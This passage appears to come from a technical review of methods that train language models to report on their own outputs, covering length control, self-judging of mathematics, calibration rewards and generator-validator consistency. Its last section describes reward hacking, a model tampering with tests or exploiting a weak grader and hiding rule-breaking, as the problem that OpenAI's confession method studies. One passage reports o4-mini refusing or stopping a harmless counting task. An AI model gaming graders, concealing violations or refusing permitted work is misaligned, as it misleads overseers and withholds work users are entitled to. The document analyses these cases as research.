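The text gives the largest drop across MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA as 2.02 points, for Qwen2.5-3B on GPQA, but the results table shows larger drops on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.49 to 74.52, a loss of 7.97 points, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 2.43 points. These losses matter to anyone who plans to use a length-trained model for mathematics, since the training set deliberately excluded mathematical problems.

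The report loss probably doesn't cause the side effects. Llama-3.1-8B trained with RL alone scored 74.15 on GSM8K, slightly below its score with LARFT. Across all sixteen combinations of model and test, training with RL alone lowered scores by an average of 1.78 points, so adding the report loss didn't make the side effects worse overall.

LARFT's small average advantage here comes entirely from one result. On IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 85.85 to 73.38 with RL-only training and to 81.35 with LARFT. Without that result, the average loss is 1.24 points with LARFT and 1.07 with RL-only training. RL-only training also raised Qwen2.5-3B's IFEval score from 73.02 to 74.10, although Zhang and colleagues say it did worse than the original on IFEval for every model. LARFT lowered that model's score to 71.34. The results therefore don't establish that practice in counting protects the ability to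 follow other instructions.

### Replications and later work

The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted LARFT in 2026. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or used LARFT as a baseline. *LIFEBench* shares several authors with LARFT, so an independent group repeating the experiment should also choose its own test prompts and calculate the length score as *LIFEBench* defines it.

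The comparison in *LARFT* leaves out other methods that improve length control without reports. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow length limits in their prompts, and these models outperformed GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral on tests with such limits. The omission matters because the report loss should be judged by what it adds to a good length-training method, and the only strong one that Zhang and colleagues tested on every model was RL only.

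*Length Value Model*, which appeared a month after LARFT, compares its method with four others for writing to an exact length, but not with LARFT. The method uses a separate estimator of the remaining length to choose among likely next tokens. On a version of *LIFEBench* with targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens, it raised the exact-length score of Qwen2.5-7B from 30.9 to 64.8 without changing the model's parameters. This 33.9-point gain isn't comparable with LARFT's 26.7-point gain over the original model, because the units, the range of targets and the way of calculating the score all differ.

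The same test included several large commercial models from early 2026. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode, scored 53.2, and GPT-5.4 in thinking mode scored 47.8. Larger models evidently had not learned exact length control by default, at least when length was measured in tokens. People usually specify length in words, so the result may not apply to ordinary requests. It is unknown whether a report loss would help models of that size, since the largest model in LARFT's experiment has 8 billion parameters.

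## Keeping count during writing, by the model or by a tool

LARFT trains a model to count the length of finished texts in the hope that it will also keep count as it writes. Other methods put a running count, written by the model or supplied by a program, into the text itself, where it can directly influence the next word. A report loss is useful only if it does something these methods can't do as well or as efficiently.

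### Models that learn to write markers

Suppose a user asks for ten words and the answer is "The museum reopens in May after repairs to the roof." The methods below add length markers to this answer. The real markers are compact codes, but they are written here in plain words. A program removes them before the user sees the text.

PositionID (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains models on text with explicit position numbers. In the simplest form, the model reports its progress by numbering each word of the answer, as in "The (1) museum (2) reopens (3)" and so on up to "roof (10)".

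*Ruler* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts a single marker at the start of the answer, as in "(about 10 words) The museum reopens in May after repairs to the roof." The nine markers stand for 10, 30, 50, 80, 150, 300, 500, 700 and more than 800 words. The training loss covers both the marker and the answer. If the request gives a length, a program inserts the matching marker. Otherwise, the model picks the marker itself, as a forecast of the answer's length. With these forecasts, between 69% and 88% of answers across six models fell within a broad range around the forecast length, such as 101 to 200 words for the 150-word marker.

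*Hansel* (Song, Lee and Ko, 2024) trains the model to write a countdown. With a marker every four words, the example becomes "(10 left) The museum (8 left) reopens in May after (4 left) repairs to the roof. (0 left)". The prompt supplies the first marker and the model writes the rest. These markers are self-reports of progress, but they require little counting. The first interval is two words, the remainder when ten is divided by four. After that, each number is four less than the last, so the model only has to decide when four words have passed. *LIFEBench* found that many models can space markers evenly but still misjudge the total, and the markers in *Hansel* keep track of that total for the model.

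A model trained this way might stop at zero even in the middle of a sentence. To prevent this, Song and colleagues start the countdown slightly too low in a fifth of the examples, so that the text runs a few words past zero. They also exclude the last ten tokens before zero from the loss, so that the model doesn't learn to write towards an unfinished ending.

They used Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, to compare this method with ordinary fine-tuning that states the target length in the prompt. On news summaries, a model fine-tuned without length information missed the target by 14.8 words on average. Stating the target reduced the error to 1.6 words, and the countdown reduced it to 0.4. Most of the gain at familiar lengths therefore came from stating the target. The countdown helped more at lengths that were rare in training. For 130-word replies in everyday dialogues,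 the error was 18.5 words with the target alone and 2.1 with the countdown. All of these texts are short, so the experiments provide little evidence about answers of 1,000 words.

*DcLM* (Chen, Yu and Li, 2026) puts more information into each marker: the target, the words written and the words left. A program counts the words and inserts the markers, so they are readings from a tool rather than self-reports by the model. With the spacing used in the paper's own annotated example, the sentence becomes "(10 asked, 0 written, 10 left) The museum reopens in May after repairs (10, 7, 3) to the (10, 9, 1) roof." The markers get closer together towards the end, where precision matters most, so a 500-word text needs only seven. The model reads the markers during training, but they are excluded from the loss.

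Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on HANNA, a collection of story prompts whose reference stories average 493 words. The average deviation from the target length fell from 21% to 0.3%, and 97% of the stories came within five words of the target. On writing tasks of up to 6,000 words, the deviation fell from 43.5% to 18.2%, which is still large. Quality on those long texts fell from 4.46 to 4.17 out of 5, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it slightly more, so the markers probably did not cause the drop.

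When the researchers included the markers in the loss, the deviation on HANNA rose to 245%. They conclude that having to generate length markers disrupts the writing. Hansel's models learn to write their markers and stay accurate, so this isn't true of markers in general. The difference may be that Hansel's models only have to predict the next number in a fixed countdown, while a DcLM marker in a 475-word story requires exact counts, such as 332 words written and 143 left.

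### Whether LARFT's comparison was fair

Zhang and colleagues retrained PositionID and Ruler on LARFT's data, and both did badly. The test was a poor fit for Ruler, because LARFT's requests run from 10 to 4,000 words and Ruler has no marker for 200 words and only one for everything above 800. A model that followed the nearest marker perfectly would write 150 words for a 200-word request and lose a quarter of the reward.

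Ruler also needs a lot of data. Li and colleagues trained it on 121,229 examples, with about 20,000 for each of the five shortest markers, whereas LARFT has 8,732 prompts. The 700-word marker had only 497 examples, and in one of their tests Ruler made Llama-3-8B worse at that length. The share of answers between 601 and 800 words fell from 25.5% to 14.5%.

The answers in the training data may also have hurt the PositionID and Ruler models. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers lowered LARFT's length scores by 14 points even without markers. If the PositionID and Ruler models learned from the same answers, some of their poor performance comes from those answers rather than the methods.

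Other researchers have also found that Ruler transfers badly. Yuan and colleagues, who attributed errors to recognising and counting words, reproduced Ruler's success on its own test set, but the same model missed exact length targets by 45 to 78% on four other sets. Xiao and colleagues got better results by retraining Ruler to answer questions from ELI5, whose answers need a paragraph or more. With Qwen3-8B, the error fell from 46.1 words to 20.8, compared with 27.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the quality score fell from 8.1 to 6.7, while ordinary fine-tuning left it unchanged.

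Ruler doesn't keep count, so its failure in LARFT is not evidence against keeping count in the text. PositionID's failure is more relevant, but a fair test would have to separate the effect of its numbering from the effect of the training answers.

### Counting because the prompt asks for it

A model can also write counts without being trained to. In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) instruct the model to draft its answer as a numbered list of words and then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. They tested six models on summaries of 20 to 5,000 words, with five attempts per length. The better of their two counting prompts beat the best plain request for four of the six models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average deviation from the requested length fell by 37.6%, to 8.8%. All the summaries were of one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, so the results may not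 carry over to other tasks.

With this method, the model can still miss the target because it stops numbering when it rewrites the draft. It could number exactly 100 words in the draft and then drop one in the final paragraph. One of the published summaries has 99 words for a target of 100, although the error may have happened in either step. The method also nearly triples the tokens needed for a 200-word answer. The answer itself takes about 270 tokens, and the numbered draft adds another 270 for the words and at least 200 for the numbers.

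*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) avoids the rewriting by having a program delete the numbers. Its prompt asks for a countdown marker before every word, as in "(10) The (9) museum (8) reopens ...". The model only has to subtract one and write one word, whereas in Hansel it has to judge when four words have passed. If each marker takes three tokens, the markers roughly triple the length of the output.

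The table shows their results for English passages of 1 to 1,000 words on any topic.

| Model | Exact length, plain request | Exact length, countdown | Average deviation, plain request | Average deviation, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% | 24% | 0.02% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% | 147% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% | 162% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% | 4% | 48% |

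Most models improved greatly. OpenAI's o4-mini hit the exact length more often, but its average error became twelve times as large because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers. Xie and Lee suspect the model mistook the countdown for an attempt to make it reveal its hidden reasoning.

The effect on answer quality is less clear than their abstract suggests. On a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1's score from a judge model dropped by almost a full point, although the abstract describes quality as preserved. Having the model write a free draft first raised the score from 4.06 to 5.33, but fewer answers had the exact length. They also give two different rates of exact lengths for GPT-4.1 with the countdown on this test, 96.3% and 74.9%. For one-sentence news summaries, their table shows that overlap with reference summaries fell by about 0.05 for both Qwen3 models, although they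 report that it stayed within 0.02 of the baseline.

Prompting remains useful because some newer models don't control length well when simply asked. In tests by Chen and colleagues on the HANNA stories, GPT-5 mini missed the requested length by 24 words on average and GPT-5.2 by 328.

### A program that supplies the count

Xiao and colleagues use a program to do all the counting, so the model needs no extra training. The program pauses the model after each sentence, inserts the number of words written so far and lets the model continue. The prompt explains what the number means. In a 200-word summary, the model might receive "(used words: 148)" after its sixth sentence and use that count to adjust how much more it writes.

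They tested the method on the government reports they had used to study length estimates. With targets of 100 to 400 words, Qwen3-8B's average error fell from 60.61 words to 21.23, and the share of summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%. The quality score fell from 4.95 to 4.93 out of 5, but both scores are so close to the maximum that the test could easily miss a small loss of quality.

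The remaining error is larger than the spacing of the counts can explain. If sentences average 24 words and a model always stops at the sentence end nearest the target, it will miss by about 6 words on average. Qwen3-8B missed by 21, so even with an exact count it often stopped at the wrong sentence.

Smaller models sometimes made even poorer use of the counts. With token targets on the same reports, the share of Qwen3-4B's summaries within ten tokens of the target rose from 12% to 21%, but its average error also rose slightly, from 58 to 61 tokens. The other summaries must therefore have missed by more, on average, than before.

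On ELI5, the counts sometimes made the answers worse. With token targets, Qwen3-8B's quality score fell from 7.83 to 6.78, and Xiao and colleagues observed that models sometimes filled the requested length at the expense of content. They therefore fine-tuned each model on its own answers to 10,240 questions, changing each target to match the answer's length. One version of the training data contained only the answers, and the other also included the running count after each sentence. The table gives the average error for word targets, with quality scores in brackets.

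| Training and counts | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.1 (8.06) | 39.6 (7.45) |
| Counts only | 20.9 (7.50) | 15.6 (7.33) |
| Fine-tuning only | 27.7 (8.08) | 29.2 (7.46) |
| Fine-tuning and counts | 14.1 (8.07) | 15.4 (7.40) |

For both models, adding counts alone reduced the error more than fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning with counts restored Qwen's quality and reduced its error further, but it hardly changed Llama's error. On sentence targets it made control worse, raising Llama's error from 0.11 sentences with counts alone to 1.54. On token targets, Qwen3-8B needed 32 steps of training with counts to match fine-tuning without counts, which took at least four times as many steps.

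MarkerGen, which Yuan and colleagues based on their error analysis, also uses an external counter. The model plans the text, writes it without a strict limit, then rewrites it while a program inserts markers that become denser towards the end. Across five models and four sets of tasks, the average error was 5.6%, compared with 18.3% for a method that plans the text, writes several versions without counts and keeps the one closest to the target. MarkerGen also used about a third fewer tokens than that method. Xiao and colleagues, who had to reimplement MarkerGen without the official code, found that it gave lower quality and larger average errors than their own method.

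### Feedback that never appears in the text

The Length Value Model (2026) uses a separate network to predict how many tokens are still to come. The prediction helps choose the next token, whereas a marker adds the count to the text. Suppose the target is 200 tokens and the model has written 150. If a full stop would probably lead to 20 more tokens and "because" to 50, the method favours "because".

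A counter gives the exact length of the text so far, but the model must still work out how much more to write to complete its argument. The network estimates the length of the remaining text, which no program can count because it doesn't exist yet. This estimate can be wrong, but the network makes a new one at every token.

This method does not train the writing model to state or use a length, yet the model's control of length improved greatly. An estimate can therefore guide the writing even if the model never receives it.

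### How the report loss compares

The advantage of a report loss over all of these methods is that the model writes normally after training, with no markers to remove, no pauses and no second network.

| Method | Extra cost while writing | Access needed | Switching from words to another unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report loss | None | Weights, for training | Probably new training |
| Countdown learned in training | A marker every few words | Weights, for training | New training examples |
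| Countdown by prompt | A marker for every word | None | A new prompt |
| External counter | A pause at each marker | Control over generation | A new counting function |
| Separate length estimator | A second network | Next-token probabilities | Probably a new estimator |

The pauses add more overhead than the counting. A server usually generates many answers at once, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that interrupting them could slow down a large service. Users of commercial models often can't interrupt generation, so they have to rely on prompting.

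A counter transfers most easily to new units, because a developer only has to change what the program counts. With the counter, Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuned models also handled character limits better than the comparison model did, although they had trained only on tokens, words and sentences. Chen and colleagues trained a model with English word counts and tested it on Chinese headlines of at most 24 characters, where the average error fell from 5.1 characters to 2.2. LARFT trained models to count English words and Chinese characters, and nobody has shown that this helps with sentences or tokens.

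The external counter has the most accurate results, but the figures come from different benchmarks. DcLM missed the target length by 0.3% on HANNA, while the same base model trained with LARFT missed by 18% on *LIFEBench*. *LIFEBench* has a much wider range of lengths and was harder for the untrained model, which missed by 45% there and by 21% on HANNA. On its own long-text benchmark, DcLM also missed by 18%. A fair comparison would require testing the methods on the same prompts, with the same definition of a word.

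### What an accurate count does for control

The correlation between estimating length and controlling it does not show whether better counting causes better control. An ablation of MarkerGen comes closer to answering this, because it varies whether the model or a program does the counting while the model still writes with markers. Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B with several marker spacings. The model missed the target length by 15.5 to 34.6% when it supplied the markers itself, and by 1.5 to 4.0% when a program supplied them.

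Part of this gap may arise because Yuan and colleagues, unusually, count punctuation marks as words. A model that leaves commas and full stops out of its count will miss the target by more than 10% even if it numbers every word correctly. This could explain why numbering each word still left an error of 15.5%, while GPT-4.1 was almost exact in Xie and Lee's countdown, which attaches punctuation to words. It can't explain the errors of over 30% when the numbers were spaced further apart and the model also had to add up longer stretches of words.

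Accurate feedback is therefore enough for much of length control, whether it comes from the model or a tool. GPT-4.1 can keep its own count if the prompt breaks counting into small enough steps, while other models do better when a program counts for them. Inserting a number improves control without any training, so models can already plan an ending to a large extent. However, Qwen3-8B still had a 21-word error, which shows that a model also has to learn how to act on the number.

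These results support the idea behind the report loss but reveal a gap in it. A marker gives the model a count as it chooses the next word, whereas in LARFT's exercise the model reports a count only after the last word. The tool experiments can't show whether practice on finished texts leads a model to keep an accurate count as it writes, because the program supplies the count throughout.

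## Reports on correctness, quality and rule-following

Besides word count, researchers have trained models to report whether a solution is correct, how highly a judge will rate an answer, and whether an answer broke any rules. These studies offer further evidence on whether practice with finished text changes how a model writes new text. The relevant results in each study are whether the reports became accurate and whether the outputs were better than they would have been without them.

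### Judging solutions in mathematics

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RISE, a method that trains models to solve mathematics problems and judge their own solutions. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program scores each one 1 if the final answer is correct, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if it isn't in the required box. The model then receives some of these solutions in judging prompts, which explain the scoring rules, and writes a critique and a score for each. It earns a reward if its score matches the program's. Each batch has 1,024 problems and 128 judging prompts, and the model learns from both in the same update.

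The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 8,523 problems and compared each with a model that had the same training without the judging. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent. The last column, calculated from the solving accuracy, is the score a RISE model would get by calling all its own solutions wrong, assuming it always used the box.

| Model | Solving, no judging practice | Solving, RISE | Judging, no judging practice | Judging, RISE | Always "wrong" |
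|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

Liu and colleagues present the 1.5B model's 48-point gain in judging accuracy as dramatic, but the model would have scored slightly higher by rejecting every solution. Without judging practice, it scored 26.8%, close to the 24.0% it would have scored by approving every solution, so much of the gain could come from switching from approval to rejection. The model did learn to distinguish some correct solutions from incorrect ones. On MATH500, where 54.6% of its solutions were correct, it judged 75.9% of them correctly. The larger models scored 8 and 12 points higher on average than they would have by giving every solution the same verdict.

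Problem solving hardly improved. The gains of 0.4 to 1.2 points came almost entirely from one of the five benchmarks, a set of problems from the 2023 AMC competition. The average gain on the other four was at most 0.3 points.

In two further experiments, changes to the training affected judging and solving differently. When the researchers increased the number of judging prompts from an eighth of the solving batch to the same number, judging kept improving, but solving rose, fell and rose again. When they replaced fresh, on-policy solutions with stored ones from a model that had already finished its training on solving, judging became much less accurate, but solving stayed about the same.

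Joint training makes it hard to see the effect of judging practice alone, because most of the reward still comes from solving. Chen, Wang and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 in their experiments on mixing and alternating the two tasks, and they trained some models only to judge. At each step, the model wrote solutions and a program labelled them right or wrong, but the model was rewarded only for judging them correctly. The researchers dropped problems that the model never solved and chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so always giving the same verdict would be right only half the time.

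| Model | Accuracy, solving practice | Accuracy, judging practice | Tokens per solution, solving practice | Tokens per solution, judging practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models that practised only judging were about as good at solving problems as those that practised solving. This differs greatly from LARFT's result, where counting practice alone barely changed adherence.

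The table doesn't show how much either kind of practice improved on the untrained model. Liu and colleagues tested the same untrained models on five of the six benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison. On those five, the untrained models averaged 15.5%, 29.8% and 41.2%, from smallest to largest, and the judging-only models averaged 25.7%, 34.1% and 43.8%. The gain is about ten points for the smallest model and under three for the largest. Some of the gain may come from Chen and colleagues' use of a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices less random.

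Part of the gain also seems to come from more consistent answers. When the 1.5B model answered each problem many times and was scored on its most common answer, the untrained version averaged 23.1% on four benchmarks and the judging-only version averaged 25.1%. The untrained model could already reach most of these answers but gave them less reliably.

Judging could help with solving because a model can check a solution by working through the problem itself and comparing the results. Rewarding the right verdict then also reinforces good solving. Practice at judging may therefore also be practice at solving, with labels based on the same reference answers. This explanation doesn't extend to counting the words in a text, which doesn't involve writing one.

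Chen and colleagues instead emphasize that the model learns to notice its own mistakes. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue. The model trained only to judge solutions recovered from these errors more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve problems. That fits their explanation, but a model that had become better at solving would probably recover more often too. They also credit error detection for the judging-only model's solutions being much shorter than those of the model trained to solve. However, the results table omits the untrained models' solution lengths, so some of the difference could be because training to solve made solutions longer.

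They also claim that practice in solving problems does little to improve judging, but this holds only for the smaller models. The table gives the percentage accuracy in judging another model's solutions.

| Model | Untrained | Solving practice | Judging practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

At 7B, practice at solving problems improved a model's judging almost as much as practice at judging did. But across different models, *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, reports that a stronger answerer isn't always a stronger judge, with OpenAI's o3 judging better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

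Accurate verdicts can improve results even if the model's individual solutions stay the same, because they help choose among several attempts. When RISE's 7B model wrote four solutions per problem, weighting the votes by the model's own verdicts raised accuracy by 1.9 points over a plain majority vote. The 3B model gained only 0.2 points. Reports of length have little value for this purpose, since a program can already pick the draft closest to the target length.

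### Stating a calibrated confidence

A model can also state how likely its answer is to be correct. These statements are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained for this with a reward they call RLCR:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. The usual reward would give 1 and 0.

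Because the model controls both the answer and the confidence, it could in principle give an absurd answer and correctly state that it has no chance of being right. The formula makes this a bad strategy. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. The average reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This average reward grows with p, so the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the reward scored only the confidence, the average would be −p(1 − p), and an answer certain to be wrong would earn as much as one certain to be right. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one also fails, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by an answer certain to be wrong.

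Damani, Puri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had reason to be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

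| Training and prompt | HotPotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Squared error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, prompt asks for analysis of uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

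The calibration reward improved calibration far more than prompting did. Prompting a model trained without this reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model kept most of its advantage without such reasoning.

A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has a calibration error of zero and a squared error of 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.24. RLCR's squared error of 0.21 is only slightly lower, so most of its improvement comes from learning the right average level of confidence. The model trained with only the correctness reward has a squared error equal to its share of wrong answers, which is the score it would get if it always claimed to be certain.

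The model trained with RLCR learned to distinguish somewhat between its right and wrong answers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on correctness alone.

Damani and colleagues conclude that improving calibration does not reduce accuracy. Their HotPotQA results roughly support this, though they show no gain in accuracy either. On other datasets, accuracy with RLCR was 2.3 points higher after training on HotPotQA but 1.6 points lower after training on mathematics. In the mathematics experiment, calibration was best when the model had a short round of supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's analyses of uncertainty before the reinforcement learning, but this lowered accuracy on other tasks to 43.8%, from 50.9% with RLCR alone.

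A separate model can also learn to make these estimates. A second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotPotQA. In mathematics, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, unless RLCR had the extra fine-tuning. However, RLCR needed only one model and was better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

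### Predicting a judge's ratings

Correctness can be checked against a reference answer, but the quality of an essay or a piece of advice depends on who judges it. SEE, which has a model follow each answer with five self-ratings from 0 to 9, therefore uses GPT-5.4's ratings as the ground truth. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 15 passes over only 160 prompts. For comparison, they trained the same model on about 5,000 prompts with RLCR's reward adapted to these ratings, but without SEE's separate fine-tuning on the judge's scores.

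The self-ratings became more accurate. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, agreement with the judge rose from 0.632 for the untrained model to 0.675 with adapted RLCR and 0.731 with SEE. Agreement is

(1 − average error / 9)²,

so these figures correspond to average errors of roughly 1.8, 1.6 and 1.3 points on the ten-point scale.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues argue that training mostly brought out an ability the model already had. They report that the judge's score was among the untrained model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits chosen at random. But random choice is too easy a baseline, because the judge gives mostly middling scores. A model that always favoured the five most common scores would also beat 50%, without using the answer at all. The untrained model predicted high and low scores less well than middling ones. After SEE, the model's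 predictions agreed well with the judge's scores across the whole range, which guessing near the middle can't explain.

It is harder to say whether the reports improved the answers. On HelpSteer2, the average quality score rose from 0.644 to 0.704 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on the three other benchmarks it rose by only 0.004 to 0.007. In direct comparisons on those benchmarks, the judge preferred SEE's answers to the untrained model's 52 to 59% of the time. However, SEE's reinforcement learning also rewards quality directly:

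reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × agreement.

The quality term could account for all the improvement in the answers. To find out what the self-ratings contributed, the researchers would have to repeat the reinforcement learning without the agreement term, which none of their published ablations does.

Some of the improvement may also be specific to GPT-5.4, which supplied the reward. The HelpSteer2 gain of 0.060 shrank to 0.036 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated the answers and to 0.024 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The methods ranked in the same order with every judge, and that order held for quality and agreement when the researchers repeated the training with Llama-3-8B. They trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure chance variation between runs.

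The verbosity ratings are the closest to LARFT's counting task. SEE trains the model to predict this rating but leaves verbosity out of the quality term, so the model practises judging how wordy its answers are without a target for how wordy they should be. Agreement on verbosity improved, as it did on the other four attributes. This result covers only the model's reports, so it doesn't show whether the same practice would help a model keep to a length limit.

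### Agreement between producing and checking

Researchers can compare a model's reports with its own answers instead of an outside measurement. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 but called "7+8=15" false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) studied such contradictions in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. The same model is the "generator" when it produces an answer and the "validator" when it checks one.

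To measure consistency in some tasks, the researchers asked the model for a correct answer half of the time and a deliberately incorrect one the other half. A consistent model has to approve the first kind and reject the second. If they had only measured how often the model approved its own answers, a model that always said "correct" would have gotten a perfect score. In other tasks, the model had to choose between two options in random order. Guessing gives about 50% in both cases. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, GPT-3.5 79% and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%.

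To improve consistency, Li and colleagues had Alpaca-30B answer many questions and check the answers, then fine-tuned it only on the cases where the answer and the check agreed. Repeating this raised the model's consistency to 93%. According to their abstract, it also improved answer quality by 16% and the accuracy of the checks by 6.3%, although the training used no labels showing which answers were correct.

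Whether this filter raises the share of correct answers depends on how well the model can check them. Take the half of the task in which the model tries to answer correctly. Let a be the share of its answers that are right, t the share of right answers it approves and f the share of wrong answers it approves. Among the pairs that survive, the share of right answers is

a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f).

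| Right answers (a) | Right answers approved (t) | Wrong answers approved (f) | Right answers after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 30% | 78% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% | 90% | 54% |

Filtering training data by a model's own judgments helps when the model approves right answers more often than wrong ones. If it approves both equally often, filtering leaves the share of right answers unchanged, and if it approves wrong answers more often, filtering makes the data worse. The last case is plausible, because whatever leads a model to make a mistake may also lead it to approve that mistake.

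Asking for deliberately wrong answers doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model treats 16 as the correct answer to 7 + 8. It will give 16 when asked for the right answer and label it correct, and it may give 15 when asked for a wrong answer and label it incorrect. Both labels are consistent with the instructions but wrong, and fine-tuning on these pairs would strengthen the error. Similarly, if a model writes 150 words, reports 200 and later confirms that figure, the two reports agree, but neither is based on a count of the words.

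Later methods extend the comparison to answers the model is unlikely to give. *RankAlign* (2025) argues that generator and validator should agree across the whole set of candidate answers. But the probability that a model gives an answer depends on more than whether the answer is right. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "What's an example of a noble gas?" Xenon is as correct as helium, but people mention it less often, so training a model to produce both equally often would serve no purpose.

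They solve this by comparing how likely the same answer is under two prompts, one that asks for a right answer and one that asks for a wrong one. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Answer | Probability when asked for a noble gas | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.004 | 100 |
| Xenon | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Hydrogen | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.1 |

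The raw probabilities put hydrogen above xenon, but the ratios put both noble gases far above hydrogen. The reasoning behind the ratio starts from an ideal model that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong unless the prompt asks for one. For such a model,

P(give the answer when asked for a right one) = P(valid) × P(choose it, if valid),

P(give the answer when asked for a wrong one) = P(invalid) × P(choose it, if invalid).

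If the answer is about equally popular in both situations, dividing the first line by the second cancels its popularity and leaves P(valid) / P(invalid), the odds a consistent validator should give. Language models aren't ideal in this way, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that requests for wrong answers may work poorly because models get little practice with them. A version of their method that needs less computation divides by the answer's probability when no question is given.

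Their training method, FLORA, takes pairs of answers to the same question and uses this loss:

loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻).

Here s is the logarithm of the ratio, with s⁺ for the answer the validator prefers and s⁻ for the other. The function σ converts their difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the generator ranks the pair in the validator's order. Where correct labels are available, the researchers add one term for producing right answers and another for judging answers correctly. They also discard labelled pairs that the validator ranked incorrectly, so that the generator doesn't learn its mistakes.

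Tests of FLORA covered instruction-following, coding and knowledge of categories. FLORA raised the correlation between generator and validator by up to 27 points over the best earlier method. It also improved the generator's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by up to 7.3 points, without making the validator worse. These gains can't be due to agreement alone, because part of the training used correct labels.

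A model can also get better at ranking responses without getting better at writing them. In one of the researchers' examples, the instruction is to write an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Before training, a short email with too few placeholders gets a higher generator score than one that follows the instruction. If FLORA reverses that order, the generator score improves, but it is calculated on emails the researchers supplied and includes the correction for frequency. Testing whether adherence improved requires having the model write new emails and counting the placeholders.

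### Confessing to broken rules

Reward can give a model an incentive to hide that it has broken a rule. Suppose a model gets full marks for a program by tampering with the tests. If admitting this lowers the reward, training discourages the admission. Adding a reward for admitting it to the reward for the answer may instead teach the model to break rules in order to confess. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method designed to avoid both incentives.

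After answering, the model receives a new instruction to write a confession. It must list the requirements that the answer should have met, assess whether the answer met each one and note anything that was unclear. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score affects only the training of the confession, and the model's admissions do not change the reward for its answer.

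The training doesn't require labels showing whether the answer complied. OpenAI assumes that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that would convince the reward model. In one experiment, the researchers used a weak model to compute both rewards. As training went on, the model exploited the weak grader in its main answers, which became less accurate by a stronger grader's standards, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it hadn't complied.

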